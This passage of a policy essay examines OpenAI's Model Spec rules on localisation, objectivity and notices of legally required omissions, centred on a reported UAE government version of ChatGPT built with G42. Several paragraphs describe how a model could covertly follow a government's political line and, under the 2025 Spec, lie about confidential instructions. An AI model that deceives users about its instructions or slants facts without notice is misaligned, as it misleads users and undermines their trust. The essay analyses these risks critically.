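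OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach them something inconsistent with it and can't cover every situation. The same day, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. The tests cover as many of its statements as possible with a few examples each, so they would be a poor way to find an omission that occurs only in one country. Finding one would require asking the same questions many times from several countries and checking each shorter answer for a notice.

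### The version for the UAE government

Semafor published its report on the same day as OpenAI's policy. According to Albergotti, OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT that would suit the UAE's language, "political outlook" and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him this version was for the country's government. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

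The claim about the monarchy's line comes from one unnamed person and describes what the UAE wanted, not what OpenAI agreed to. The details were still under discussion. OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT to the public in the UAE, restricting only content that Emirati law prohibits.

| | Consumer ChatGPT in the UAE | Version for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Omissions that Emirati law requires | Local dialect, perhaps content restrictions and a political line |
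| Red lines | Apply | Apply |
| Objectivity | Localisation can't override it, except to comply with the law | A default that explicit instructions can override |
| Notice of omissions | Promised | Encouraged but probably not required |

The UAE's hope clearly conflicts with the "objective point of view" rule, at least for questions about politics. If someone asks whether the UAE was right to prosecute people for posting real videos of missile attacks, the model should describe significant views fairly and present the strongest case for each. It would give the Attorney General's argument that such footage exposes the country's defences, and Amnesty International's objection that the laws are vague. A chatbot that followed the monarchy's line would presumably give the Attorney General's argument and play down Amnesty's objection.

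For the consumer version, that would break OpenAI's promise. If a local law required ChatGPT to leave out Amnesty's objection, the user should get a notice. More respectful language about the ruling family would be acceptable, because the policy lets localisation affect tone.

The rule is much weaker for the government version. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks for the model's opinion, the correct response is to argue against affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A government could presumably give the same kind of instruction about its foreign policy, subject to the red lines and OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid some forms of intentional deception.

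Asking the model about its instructions might not help. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential, and should lie as a last resort rather than reveal them. An official who asked whether the chatbot had been told to support the government might therefore get a refusal or even a false "no".

The consumer promises probably don't cover this version. OpenAI only encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them, because the promises "may not make sense in all cases". OpenAI justifies this by saying that anyone who wants a transparent answer can always use the consumer ChatGPT. That is reasonable for a civil servant with a phone, but less convincing for someone who doesn't know that the version at work is different.

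The red lines apply to the government version, but a chatbot that favors the government's political position may not cross them. Ministries have long written talking points for their own staff, and a chatbot that helps an official draft a speech supporting official policy isn't manipulating that official. If the government put the same chatbot in a public app and presented it as neutral, the case for calling it manipulation would be much stronger. OpenAI's promises to consumers might still not apply, because the government would be supplying the chatbot.

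This gap also exists outside monarchies. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for schools and universities, so it probably counts as an organisation's subscription. If so, OpenAI only encourages the school authorities to follow the rule on objectivity, although nothing suggests that Estonia wants to depart from it.

In March 2026 OpenAI also pledged never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Taken literally, the pledge wouldn't prevent the company from training a bias into a model. The localisation policy protects consumers better because it covers any change in the balance of facts, whatever the method.

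OpenAI presented its country programme as an alternative to "authoritarian versions of AI", and critics could fairly question whether a chatbot that reflects a monarchy's political views is such an alternative. OpenAI also has a financial tie to G42, which backs MGX, an investment company that bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI could reply that a government could otherwise adapt a downloadable model with no red lines. Albergotti expects governments to have less control over AI than over social media, because chatbots are unpredictable, users can prompt them to bypass restrictions, and some open models are now small enough to run on a phone.

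### The 2026 revision and the Abu Dhabi agreements

OpenAI published a new Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that the red-line principles were unchanged and the chain of command was fundamentally the same. The consumer promises and the exception for legal compliance have very likely survived, because both are in the section on red lines in the 2025 text. His finding doesn't cover the wording of the objectivity rule, which is in another part of the document.

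Some of the changes could still affect country versions. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". Root rules outrank the objectivity rule, so this strengthens the case for following a national speech law when it conflicts with that rule.

OpenAI also added a default about following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could matter more than the change on laws. In a country where people rarely discuss homosexuality in public, a model might give a shorter or vaguer answer to follow local norms, even if no law required it. The February notice covers only omissions that a law requires, so the user might never learn that the answer had been changed. The rule on the balance of facts should prevent this, but a model would have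 to distinguish between wording an answer politely and leaving facts out.

Four days after the new Spec came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi. The main one is a partnership with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC to use AI across ADNOC's operations, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). Others concern public services and schools, according to the headline of The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). A local ChatGPT would suit public services or schools, but these descriptions don't establish whether the agreements include the version in Semafor's report, or whether that version exists yet. If schools did use it, its political line would affect children as well as officials.

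### Other developers

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that leading developers around the world have begun to publish written policies for how their models should behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A policy like Anthropic's may work better for a law nobody anticipated, but outsiders would find it harder to prove that an omission broke a specific promise.

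The evidence discussed so far on the other large American developers concerns what their products do and doesn't establish a policy on national law. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thai law as its reason for refusing, but that doesn't show whether Google has a rule about citing laws. Apple's filing in China went to the regulator rather than to users, and Microsoft's optional cloud filters leave part of the decision to its customers. None of this shows whether Anthropic, Google, Apple or Microsoft would tell a user that a national law had shortened an answer.
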